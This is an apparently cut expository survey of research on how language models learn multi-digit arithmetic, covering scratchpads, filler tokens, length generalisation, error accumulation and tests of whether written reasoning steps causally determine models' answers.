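Multiplying 12 by 34 shows what the networks had to learn. We number the digits from the right, starting at 0. The digit at position *k* of the product comes from multiplying every pair of digits, one from each number, whose positions add up to *k*, then adding the results and any carry. Position 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Position 1 gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. Position 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408. With four-digit numbers, position 3 combines four products and a carry that depends on six other products.

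The main experiment used a network with two layers and four attention heads, trained from scratch on 80,800 examples that gave the digits in reverse order. When trained only on problems and answers, it got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

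The researchers then trained a network of the original size with a method called *implicit chain of thought*. The network first learned to write out the partial products and running sums before the answer. After each pass through the training data, they removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The finished network wrote no steps and got all 1,000 test products right.

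The two networks had the same size and design, so suitable weights must have existed for both, but ordinary training failed to find them. In the successful network, the first layer computes products of pairs of digits and stores them at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieves the ones needed. The network also represents digits as positions on circles, much like those Kantamneni and Tegmark found for addition.

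Bai and colleagues confirmed the explanation by adding one extra training target to the ordinary method. They trained two attention heads to also predict the running total, including the carry, at each digit of the answer. This raised accuracy to 99%, again without written steps. The extra target closely resembles the hints that failed on shuffles, but it worked here because multiplying four-digit numbers doesn't need more depth than the network has.

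Gradual removal works on longer numbers too. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced implicit chain of thought in a more complicated form, with a second network trained to predict the internal states of a teacher that writes its steps. The simpler method comes from Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, who tested it on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model with 117 million parameters:

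| Digits in each number | Writes its steps | Trained to answer directly | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The model learned to solve problems with nine-digit numbers without writing out 246 tokens of working, which made it 11 times faster. The method failed at 11 digits, where the model couldn't internalize all the steps, but with only part of the working removed, it still got over 70% right at four times the original speed. The model was trained and tested separately at each length, so these results don't show that it could handle numbers longer than those it was trained on.

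Ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly. Deng and colleagues list the 2-billion-parameter model MathGLM-2B at 95% accuracy on four-digit multiplication and 90% on five-digit, without written steps. Size and training data can evidently make up for much of the missing guidance.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way we write numbers, which puts digits that belong together far apart in a line of text. If the products of all pairs of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and the paper reports that a network with 321 parameters is enough. However, that network applies the same local rule repeatedly, so it also gets the repeated steps that a single forward pass lacks. The paper describes chain of thought as only a partial remedy,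 because it adds steps but keeps the one-dimensional layout.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a general measure of how hard a task is to learn, which they call its *globality degree*. It is the smallest number of input tokens you have to look at together to do noticeably better than chance, given how often each token occurs. They conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do noticeably better than chance only if this number stays constant as the inputs get longer.

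Their main example is the task of deciding whether two points lie on the same closed loop, given a list of the links between points. Either all 2*n* points form one loop or they form two loops of *n* points each. Any *n* − 1 of the links look the same in both cases, so fewer than *n* links give no information about the answer. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once *n* reached 7. Abbe and colleagues prove that the barrier exists for a variant with three loops, assuming random initial weights and an idealised form of training. For other tasks it remains a conjecture.

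By this measure, adding two random numbers is easy to start learning, because the leading digits of the inputs are usually enough to give the first digit of the answer. The middle digits of a long product are plausibly harder, because a few input digits reveal little about them.

A scratchpad can lower the barrier, but only if the network learns what to write in it. Abbe and colleagues extend their proof to an "agnostic" scratchpad, where training doesn't guide what the network writes, and find that the barrier remains. An "educated" scratchpad comes with examples of useful intermediate results. Each new token then depends on only a few earlier ones, so every step is easy to learn even if the whole task isn't. These results concern networks trained from scratch. A large language model has already been trained on much worked arithmetic, so it probably doesn't start from an agnostic scratchpad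 even if nobody corrects its steps.

The *inductive* scratchpad goes further by having the network compute each new state from the previous one, in the same way every time, instead of from an ever longer history. For addition, the state could be the current column, the carry and the digits written so far. Networks trained with this format on additions of up to 10 digits could handle 18, and with another way of writing the numbers they went from 4 digits to 26. They generalise further than memorising more cases would allow, but still not to every length.

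### Writing dots instead of steps

A longer answer also takes more forward passes, whatever the tokens are. Researchers test the effect of the extra passes alone with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer.

The network processes every dot with all its layers, and later positions can use the results. But the dots carry no results back to the bottom of the network. Because the dots are known in advance, the network can process them in parallel, and a calculation can still only move upwards through the layers. In circuit terms, filler makes the network wider without making it deeper. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer therefore stays within TC⁰ even with a polynomial number of filler tokens.

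So filler could still help on problems with many independent parts. Pfau and colleagues gave a network lists of short digit strings and had it decide whether any three strings in a list add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both places. A four-layer network with 34 million parameters was always right on lists of 12 strings when it had filler tokens, but was right 66% of the time without them, which is near chance.

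The model learned to use the dots only when its training mixed examples containing dots with examples that wrote out the sum of every pair, which can all be computed in parallel. Training on dots alone didn't help, and neither did adding examples with ordinary step-by-step working, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues expected integer addition to be a poor candidate for filler in large models because its structure isn't rich enough.

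Earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 found no benefit from filler, but some newer models do benefit without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Its accuracy on sums of two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, which makes sense because the model can't start on a question it hasn't read.

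The researchers could read intermediate values, such as Mozart's age, from the model's internal activity at the dots. To test whether the answer depended on this activity, they copied the activity from one system of equations into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The answer changed in about 35% of cases, but it matched the answer to the first system in only 6%.

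Where the values appear in DeepSeek also fits the theory. With dots, they appear in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answers at once, but spread over more positions. When the model writes its working, each value instead appears just before the position where it is written down.

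## Whether written steps amount to a general procedure

In theory, some transformer can carry out the schoolbook method on numbers of any length by writing down its steps, but training may not produce one. The models whose internals researchers have studied do small sums with a patchwork of partial rules. There is a good argument that their written steps can still be more than a longer patchwork, because a written procedure requires very little computation in each forward pass.

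For addition, the argument needs four claims:

1. One column presents only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and this number doesn't grow with the length of the sum.
2. A forward pass can get all 200 right, by whatever mixture of rules.
3. The model can find the two digits that belong to each column, and it can tell when no columns are left.
4. It makes so few mistakes that a long run of columns usually comes out right.

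If all of this is true, the model gets the units column right and writes down a correct carry. The tens column then has three correct inputs, so its digit and carry are also correct, as are those of every later column. The model and its scratchpad together carry out a general procedure, although nothing inside the model looks like the schoolbook method.

If the argument holds, the model is also easier to check, because a person can go through all 200 possible columns but not all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

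David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton made an early version of this argument in 1986, about people. They thought that the mind works mostly by recognising patterns, so they had to explain how it manages mathematics and logic. Most people can't look at 343 × 822 and see the answer, but they can learn to write one number above the other and see that a 6 belongs under the 3 and the 2. Writing the 6 changes the page, and the next step is then just as easy to see. The researchers added that people can learn to imagine the page instead of writing on it, much as some networks in the last section learned to multiply without the steps they had first written out. They called their own account overly simplistic.

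For a person with a pencil, finding the next column is trivial. For a language model, it may be harder than the adding.

### Four missing cases out of 200

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tested whether models learn the rules of arithmetic or rely on similar examples. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Of the 10,000 possible sums, they left out the 441 in which both numbers are from 40 to 60.

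Without written steps, GPT-2 correctly answered the left-out sums near the edges of the square but failed towards the middle, where the training set had no close neighbours. When the researchers instead held back a random 30% of the sums, the model got all of them right. A model can therefore pass a random test while relying heavily on similar examples.

The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write out each column and its carry. It did much better in the square, and the remaining failures now formed two triangles, where accuracy was close to zero. The model could do 42 + 43, for example, but not 47 + 48. The steps for 47 + 48 are 7 + 8 = 15 (write 5, carry 1) and 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the step 4 + 4 + 1 comes up only when both numbers are in the forties, and all of those sums were in the missing square. The model had seen 4 + 4 without a carry many times, in the units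 column.

Hu and colleagues conclude that even a scratchpad doesn't teach a model to reason by rules, since the model repeats steps it has seen and can't extend them to new ones. GPT-2 evidently couldn't work out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4 = 8, which a person can do once they understand that the carry is just one more number to add.

But their own definition allows a different conclusion. They count reasoning as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of "unit rules" that a training set of reasonable size can easily cover. They accept that people also memorise single-digit sums. A table of 200 columns easily meets this definition. The missing square removed only four of its entries: 4 + 4 + 1, 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 and 5 + 5 + 1. On this reading, GPT-2 was following the procedure with four entries missing from its table, including the 4 + 4 + 1 needed for 47 + 48.

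If the table reading is right, the model should use the same table in every column. The evidence on this is mixed. GPT-2 could apply 4 + 4 = 8 in the tens column after seeing it only in the units column, as a shared table would allow. But the larger of the two triangles is a problem for this reading, because its long side follows the line where the tens column starts to carry, so it seems to include sums such as 52 + 53. In the tens column, these need only 5 + 5 with no incoming carry, which the model had often seen in the units column. Hu and colleagues attribute the failures there to the lack of any training sum with 5 + 5 in the tens column. If a model needs separate examples for each column, it needs 200 more cases for every extra digit, and the argument for a general procedure fails.

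A smaller square causes a similar difficulty. When both left-out numbers lay between 45 and 55, all 200 cases remained in the training set, including twenty sums that use 4 + 4 + 1. GPT-2 got every left-out sum right when it answered directly, but did worse with a scratchpad. Some of this may be noise, since the researchers sampled ten answers per sum with some randomness and a scratchpad has more steps where an error can occur. Still, a complete table of cases should have been enough for GPT-2 to get the left-out sums right with a scratchpad.

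With the scratchpad, GPT-2 relied on familiar steps instead of similar sums. This is progress, but the model probably didn't learn a single addition table that it used for every column.

Stronger models lost less accuracy on sums left out of training, at least when they answered directly. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on addition in base 9, which is rarer in ordinary text, and left out a large square of sums. It got 97.5% of the sums in the square right, compared with nearly 100% elsewhere. Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, showed no clear drop in accuracy on the base-9 sums left out of its training. A drop appeared when the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so familiarity with digits probably contributed to its earlier success.

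Blank entries are unlikely to cause errors when a current model does ordinary addition, because its training text must contain all 200 columns many times over. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right in 2020. Getting a column right in the middle of a long calculation is harder. In one example from Hu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B used a scratchpad to add 687042 and 86208. It correctly wrote 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 for the hundreds column but then recorded a carry of 1 instead of 0, so its answer was 774250 instead of 773250.

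### Giving the model the rule

Hu and colleagues suspected that training a model on ordinary scratchpads is like teaching a child to add by showing examples without explaining them. Their remedy, *rule-following fine-tuning*, trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Each prompt includes a short Python program for column addition, and the model learns to work through it, quoting each instruction before carrying it out and then writing the new value of every variable. For 59 + 13, it removes the 9 and the 3 from the ends of the two lists of digits, quotes the line "total=digit1+digit2+carry", fills in 9 + 3 + 0 = 12, writes 2 and sets the carry to 1. Then it checks whether any digits remain and repeats the steps with the 5 and the 1.

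Llama-2-7B, trained in this way on numbers of one to five digits, got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right (90.1% according to an appendix table). With an ordinary scratchpad it scored below 40%. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to get more than 95% of twelve-digit sums right. With so few examples, an ordinary scratchpad did worse than direct answers, perhaps because the new format disrupted a way of adding that already worked fairly well. Using 5,000 examples fixed this, but rule-following with 100 examples was still better.

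Removing the program from the prompt made little difference, while removing the quoted lines from the working hurt performance the most. The benefit therefore seems to come more from having the current instruction right next to the step that uses it than from having the whole program in the prompt.

Hu and colleagues report that the models always chose the right instruction and made mistakes only when carrying out basic operations. For example, a model asked to remove the last item from the list [9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7] would occasionally remove two. Such errors became more common as the numbers grew. The models had apparently learned when to perform each operation, which one might not expect of a collection of heuristics, but they couldn't reliably edit a list of digits correctly.

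These results come from models that are now several generations old, and they depend on a format built for one task. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the format takes careful design and that they focused on fine-tuned models. The results show that such models could learn to execute a written procedure on problems much longer than those in their training data, but they provide little evidence about what a model does when it chooses which steps to write.

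### Finding the next column

The schoolbook method starts at the right-hand end of each number and moves left. But language models process text from left to right, and they are bad at counting back from the end of a list.

In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of letters or words and asked for the item at a given position. With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, misidentified the second-to-last of four letters 27% of the time. On lists of 20 letters, the open model Qwen3.5-9B found the *n*th item from the start 83.9% of the time but the *n*th from the end only 16.1% of the time. Qwen could count the items almost perfectly, so miscounting alone doesn't explain the gap.

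Zhang and colleagues speculate that a model can tag each item with its position as it reads, which makes "third from the start" easy to look up, but that it has to locate the end and subtract to find "third from the end". Written reasoning helped some models. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could write up to 256 tokens before answering, its average score over four kinds of position question rose from 63% to 94%. Two smaller models gained little or nothing.

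These tests didn't use digits in a sum, where models have had far more practice, but the same kind of mistake occurs there too. Llama-2-7B began a scratchpad for 496943 + 2382 with 4 + 2 + 0, failing to pick out the 3 at the end of the longer number. Asking for "the digit before the one I just used" doesn't solve the problem, because digits repeat, and the 7 in 4787 could be in the hundreds or the units place.

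Nye and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by making the numbers shrink. In their format, each line repeats only the digits that the model hasn't yet used. For the running example, the working would look roughly like this, with C for the carry:

```
4787 + 5216,        C: 0
478  + 521,   3     C: 1
47   + 52,    03    C: 1
4    + 5,     003   C: 1
     ,        0003  C: 1
10003
```

In a scratchpad for addition, the next column to add is always at the end of the remaining digits, and the model can stop when no digits remain. Nye and colleagues trained models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on sums of one to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. The models failed completely on the longer sums without a scratchpad, but with one, they improved steadily as model size increased. This was an important result in 2021, but a test on two extra digits is weak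 evidence that the models learned a method that works at every length.

The format also requires the model to copy the remaining digits on every line. That means copying 12 digits for two four-digit numbers and 9,900 for two 100-digit numbers, not counting the answer, which is also repeated. A scratchpad with one short line per column avoids the copying, but then the model has to find each digit in the original numbers. Either way, some of the difficulty of a long sum comes from copying or finding digits.

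Researchers have tried several other ways to make the next column easier to find:

- **Reversed formats** put the units digit first, so that the model can move through the numbers in the order in which it reads.
- **Index hints** put a label before each digit, as in a4 b7 c8 d7 + a5 b2 c1 d6. To add the units, the model looks for the two digits labelled d. This replaces a search by position with a search by content, which language models do much better.
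- **Position coupling** changes the position numbers that the network receives along with its tokens. Digits with the same place value get the same number, so the two units digits match automatically.

The last two techniques, labelling the digits and coupling their positions, do part of the schoolbook method for the model. They line up the numbers at the right, which is the method's first step. Success on longer numbers then shows that the model can repeat a column step once the columns are marked, but not that it would find the columns in a plain sum. Hu and colleagues complain more broadly that earlier work on *length generalisation* (correct performance on numbers longer than any in training) relied on tricks designed for each task and on small transformers trained from scratch. The inductive scratchpad, which took networks from 10 digits to 18, also belongs with this work.

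### Formats that don't have the intended effect

A model given a helpful format won't necessarily learn the method its designer intended. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a network with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers of up to three digits. It learned the digits of the answer in order from thousands to units, the opposite of the direction in which carries move. It learned them in the same order even when it had to write the units digit first.

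The researchers explain this by how much each input digit, taken alone, helps predict each digit of the sum. If the four numbers are random, knowing one digit of one number gives no information about the sum's tens or units digit, because the other numbers could make it anything. But a large hundreds digit in one number makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely, so the network can start learning there. Once it can predict the thousands digit, and with it the carry out of the hundreds column, the digits in that column give information about the sum's hundreds digit. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit with a random one in training, the network failed to learn the lower digits at all, even after 400,000 steps.

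The network behaved as if it were estimating the total. Its errors, measured as whole numbers, formed a bell curve around the right answer that narrowed as training went on. This is very different from carrying out the schoolbook method, even though the reversed format made that method easy to represent.

Scratchpads didn't change the learning order in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but neither of the two formats they tried recorded the carries. The more detailed one split the numbers by place value and totalled each column. For 412 + 385 + 127 + 269, that gives 10 hundreds, 17 tens and 23 units, followed directly by the answer, 1193. The model still has to do the carrying itself when it combines 1,000, 170 and 23 in one step. The experiment is good evidence that showing some intermediate results isn't enough to change the order, but it isn't evidence against a scratchpad that records every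 carry.

In the same study, ten open language models solved word problems that involved adding up purchases. All ten became less accurate as the researchers added one to six more customers. A common mistake was to leave out a term or include it twice. The extra additions were no harder than the original ones, so this looks like another failure to track which terms have already been added.

### How small errors add up

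If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and it never corrects one, then it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*ᵗ. With *p* = 0.999, the chance of getting every step right is 0.95 for 50 steps and 0.37 for 1,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

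*H* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

If errors are independent, a model with per-step accuracy *p* = 0.999 has a one-half chance of completing about 693 steps without error. At *p* = 0.9999, it has the same chance of completing about 6,931. This improvement would be hard to detect on a test of single columns, but it lets the model complete sums ten times as long at the same success rate.

The number of steps grows faster in multiplication. Two 50-digit numbers have 2,500 pairs of digits to multiply, and at 0.999 accuracy per step, the chance of getting every product right is about 8%, before any adding. Copying errors also accumulate. If a model miscopied one digit in 10,000, it would make all 9,900 copies in a shrinking 100-digit sum correctly only 37% of the time.

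Scratchpads offer some protection against small errors building up. Inside the network, a value can be slightly off, and the inaccuracy can grow from layer to layer. To write the value down, the model has to choose one token, so if it writes a 3, later steps start from exactly 3. Nye and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for using a scratchpad. However, if the model writes the wrong digit, later steps start from that wrong digit.

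The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout, and the results for rule-following fine-tuning let us check this. If each column had the same chance of going wrong at every length, the rate calculated from six-digit sums should match the rate from nine-digit sums. For Llama-2-7B it doesn't:

| Digits in the sum | Sums correct | Implied error rate per column |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.6% | 0.07% |
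| 7 | 99.4% | 0.09% |
| 8 | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 1.2% |

The error rate rises about seventeenfold over three extra digits. Longer lists require only a little over twice as much copying, which can't fully explain the increase. The model seems to execute the procedure less well as inputs get further from the lengths it trained on. If it were following a general procedure with occasional slips, the error rate would rise much more slowly.

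### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues studied why models get worse during long tasks. They gave each model a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The instructions and all the facts were in the prompt, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

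Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without written reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. The chance of a new mistake also increased over time. (The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.)

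To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. They call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a system trained to continue text may follow a run of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too got worse when it did.

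Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This doesn't settle what happens within a single long scratchpad, because the software removed the model's earlier reasoning after each turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models without this training a record that included worked steps, errors still led to more errors.

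A second experiment is closer to a long sum. The researchers gave the model many words at once and looked for the most it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, none of the models they tried, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could add more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error per 9,750 steps, and Gemini's implies about one per 540. At GPT-5's rate, a model would get a 1,000-column addition right about 90% of the time. Both models are from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

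But adding many small numbers is a different task from adding two long ones. Positive and negative values largely cancel out in this test, so even after 2,176 of them the total is typically no more than a few thousand. The model never has to find a 600th digit or pass a carry through a long row of nines. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a model could add the numbers in groups and combine the results, rather than work through them one at a time. They report only one length per model, at one success rate, so we can't tell whether the error rate stayed level or had started to climb.

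GPT-5 got its high score in Kreitner and colleagues' tests by adding and subtracting long numbers. Even if it used no hidden calculator, the score is good evidence that it can handle 15-digit numbers but only weak evidence about whether it can handle 150-digit ones.

### What "any length" can reasonably mean

If "works at any length" means that the success rate never falls, no model with written steps meets the standard. With any fixed chance of error per step, the chance of getting all *t* steps right, *p*ᵗ, eventually approaches zero. A model can also fit only so much text into its input. But people working with pencil and paper also fail this standard, and even ordinary computers run out of memory. We still consider the schoolbook method general. The method is the list of instructions, and its generality doesn't depend on how reliably someone carries it out.

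A fairer standard is how failures increase with the length of the numbers. A model that executes a general procedure with occasional slips should make about the same number of errors per column at every length, and should not consistently fail on any particular column. If it checks its work, its accuracy may be higher than *p*ᵗ. A model that uses a longer patchwork of heuristics should fail more often on unfamiliar columns, or lose accuracy quickly once the numbers are longer than those in its training.

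The older models do not meet this standard. GPT-2 had trouble with steps in places where it hadn't seen them, and Llama-2-7B made more errors per column with each extra digit, even after training designed to prevent this. They had learned parts of the procedure, and the rule-following models had learned most of it, but how well they carried it out still depended on length.

The case for a general procedure is stronger with recent reasoning models. They can do hundreds or thousands of small steps in a format that nobody designed for them, with an error rate low enough for very long sums, so they can probably do column addition well past the lengths at which direct answers become unreliable. Their error rate may still rise on long numbers, where it is harder to keep track of the current digit.

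It is also unclear how often language models use the column method when the prompt doesn't specify one. A model might split 4787 + 5216 into thousands and remainders, or estimate the total and then correct it. Some of these methods are also general, but each has different unit steps and can lose a digit in different ways. A reader can't tell from a correct total which method the model used, and the written steps are reliable evidence only if the model computed its answer from them.

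## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model can write out every column of 4787 + 5216 correctly and still get 10003 some other way. To test whether the model used the written steps, researchers change something in them and check the answer. The answer *causally depends* on a written value if changing that value changes the answer to what the procedure would give with the new value.

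Written steps can be correct or improve accuracy even when the answer doesn't depend on their content. Claude's account of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 was correct but played no part in its answer, and rows of dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy. A probe may also recover a carry from a network's internal activity even if the network never uses that carry.

### Changing one carry

The basic test, described earlier for 4787 + 5216, is to change the carry out of the hundreds column from 1 to 0 and see whether the answer becomes 9003. The experimenter also has to delete everything below the changed carry. Otherwise the last line still reads "answer: 10003", and the model can copy it without using any carry.

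An answer of 10003 is harder to interpret than 9003, because the model may have ignored the carry or may have corrected the mistake, since 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 should carry a 1. Any other answer means that the edit disturbed the calculation, but not that the model was following the procedure. A test that only measures how far accuracy falls can't distinguish such an answer from 9003, since both are wrong.

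Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this test on long multiplication. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to multiply by one digit of the second number at a time, writing a digit and a carry at each step, then add up the partial products. They then replaced one number in its written steps with a random one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

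One of their examples includes 8493 × 7. The first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. The researchers changed the carry to 4, so the next step should give 63 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, which changes the tens digit from 5 to 7. As expected, the model gave 59471 instead of 59451.

Over 9,999 such edits to products of four-digit numbers, the final answer exactly matched the prediction 7,383 times, or 74%. These answers have seven or eight digits, so chance can't explain many of the matches.

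The most common failure, in 1,291 of the 2,616 cases, was a shortcut, usually when the model was multiplying by 0 or 1. In one case, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model computed 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave 7967000 as the result of that line. It had apparently copied 7967 and appended the zeros, ignoring the digits it had just written.

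The 74% could be too low as a measure of dependence, because in 767 of the failures the model added up the partial products wrongly, which can happen even if it uses every written value. It could also be too high, since some of the edits changed the final result itself, and the model only had to copy the new number to succeed. Zhu and colleagues don't give separate success rates for edits at different places in the working.

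They also found that the model did about as well when they trained it on working that left out words such as "carry" and "digit" and kept only numbers and symbols. This supports the idea that the model relies on the written values. But the experiment used one small model, trained on about 90,000 examples in the same format. It shows that a model can learn to calculate from what it writes, but it doesn't show whether models do so when the steps aren't prescribed.

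### When the answer takes shape

Another approach is to check when the answer forms inside the network. If it forms before the model starts writing, the answer may not depend on the written steps.

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) looked for this dependence on the written steps in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three solved examples showed the model how to write out the steps, including B = 5, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6. Every value was a single digit, so there were no carries.

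The researchers trained a separate probe for each position in the text and each layer. While Qwen2.5-7B was reading the problem, the best probe recovered B in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. Once the model was writing its steps, probes recovered both values almost every time, but only around the point where the model wrote each value down. When the problem included a spare equation that the answer didn't need, the probes never recovered the spare value more than 44% of the time.

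Probes can't show that the model uses a value, so Kudo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time. Copying within the written steps often switched the final answer to that of the other problem, while copying within the problem statement had little effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, even the equation B = 2 + 3, where the probes had found partial information about B, had almost no influence on the later line B = 5. Some other models showed a weak influence.

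Each step also relied mainly on the most recent appearance of the value it needed. For example, the line A = 1 + 5 depended on B = 5 and hardly at all on the original B = 2 + 3. A scratchpad should work this way, with each result replacing the calculation that produced it.

Kudo and colleagues call the steps faithful, meaning that the final answer depends on them. They set aside whether something inside the model had already determined which steps it would write. They also acknowledge that a model may behave differently when a task is too easy to need written steps, and 4787 + 5216 may well be that easy for a current model.

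### Copying the answer from the last line

The *readout* is the last stage, in which the model turns its written steps into a stated answer. In small models, this can be little more than copying.

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems. Liu took problems that each model had solved, altered its written solution, added the marker that normally comes before the final answer, and let the model fill in the number. These are the shares of correct answers:

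| What the model sees after the problem | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers in the steps, right answer | 100% | 99% | 58% |
| Right steps, wrong answer | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Right steps, no answer | 40% | 18% | 6% |
| No steps | 11% | 2% | 1% |

(Gemma's scores are hard to compare with the others because it got only 60% right even with its own unaltered solution, so the procedure itself seems to have disrupted it.)

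When the written steps were correct but the final answer was wrong, Qwen and Llama gave that wrong answer more than 90% of the time. When Liu cut the text off before the answer first appeared, Qwen finished the calculation correctly in 40% of cases, far more often than it solved the problem with no steps. About three quarters of these successes needed only one more operation. The models had some ability to finish the calculation themselves, but they usually repeated a written answer when there was one.

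The models copied the last number much more often when it was presented as an answer. Liu added a wrong number after a correct solution and varied the wording that introduced it. When the wording was "the answer is", Qwen gave the wrong number as its answer in 89% of cases and Llama in 88%. The rates were 45% and 26% for a bare number, and 21% and 34% for one introduced by "Note:".

Liu also let the models solve problems without interference. The models' final answers matched the last number in their working 96 to 97% of the time, and their wrong answers matched it at least 90% of the time. Liu treats the wrong answers as further evidence of copying. But they are weak evidence that the steps don't matter, because a model that made a mistake in its second step and worked correctly from there would show the same match. Liu makes no claim about how the models produced the steps.

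Once a model has written "answer: 10003", copying that answer is correct. A model could calculate every column from the previous carry and then copy the result, which would pass Zhu and colleagues' test but fail Liu's. This is because Zhu and colleagues deleted the later steps, so the model had to calculate them again, while Liu left the later text in place and tested only how the model read it.

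### What many corruption tests measure

Researchers often study written reasoning by damaging parts of it and measuring how far accuracy falls. They assume that the important calculation happens in the part that causes the largest fall. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this assumption can be misleading.

Solutions in GSM8K usually end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia damaged the last third of these solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. Most of this drop came from changing the stated answer rather than from damaging the last reasoning steps. After Garcia removed only the answer sentence, damaging the last third reduced accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

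Which part of the written steps appears to matter most also depends on their format. Garcia wrote 60 problems in which the early steps extracted the necessary quantities and the last steps didn't state the answer. On these problems, damaging the first third caused the largest drop, 77 points.

Garcia tested this more directly by pairing correct reasoning with a sentence that stated a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1%. When generating a solution, models settled on their answer early less than 5% of the time. The problem is therefore mainly in how they read finished solutions, which fits Liu's results.

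Liu found much less copying in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B copied the wrong number in 9.5% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 5 to 32%, depending on the number. A difference between the tests may explain why these results look inconsistent with Garcia's for models of similar size. Liu left the correct answer in place and added a wrong one after it, while Garcia gave the models only the wrong answer.

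The 32-billion-parameter model may have solved the problem again from the question, which is easy for a model of that size, so its results don't show that it calculated from the written steps. Garcia therefore recommends that researchers first measure accuracy with the question alone. If the model does about as well without the solution, its accuracy on damaged solutions can't show whether it uses the steps. Researchers should also check where the answer appears in the format, and damage every part of the solution in turn.

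Arithmetic allows a stricter test than word problems, because the procedure gives an exact expected answer for every edit. In a long addition, a researcher could change the carry in one column, delete the text after it, and have the model continue from there, repeating this for each column and counting only totals that exactly match the expected ones. The sums should be too hard for the model to do in one forward pass, so that it can't compute the answer without the written steps.

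### One model at three stages of training

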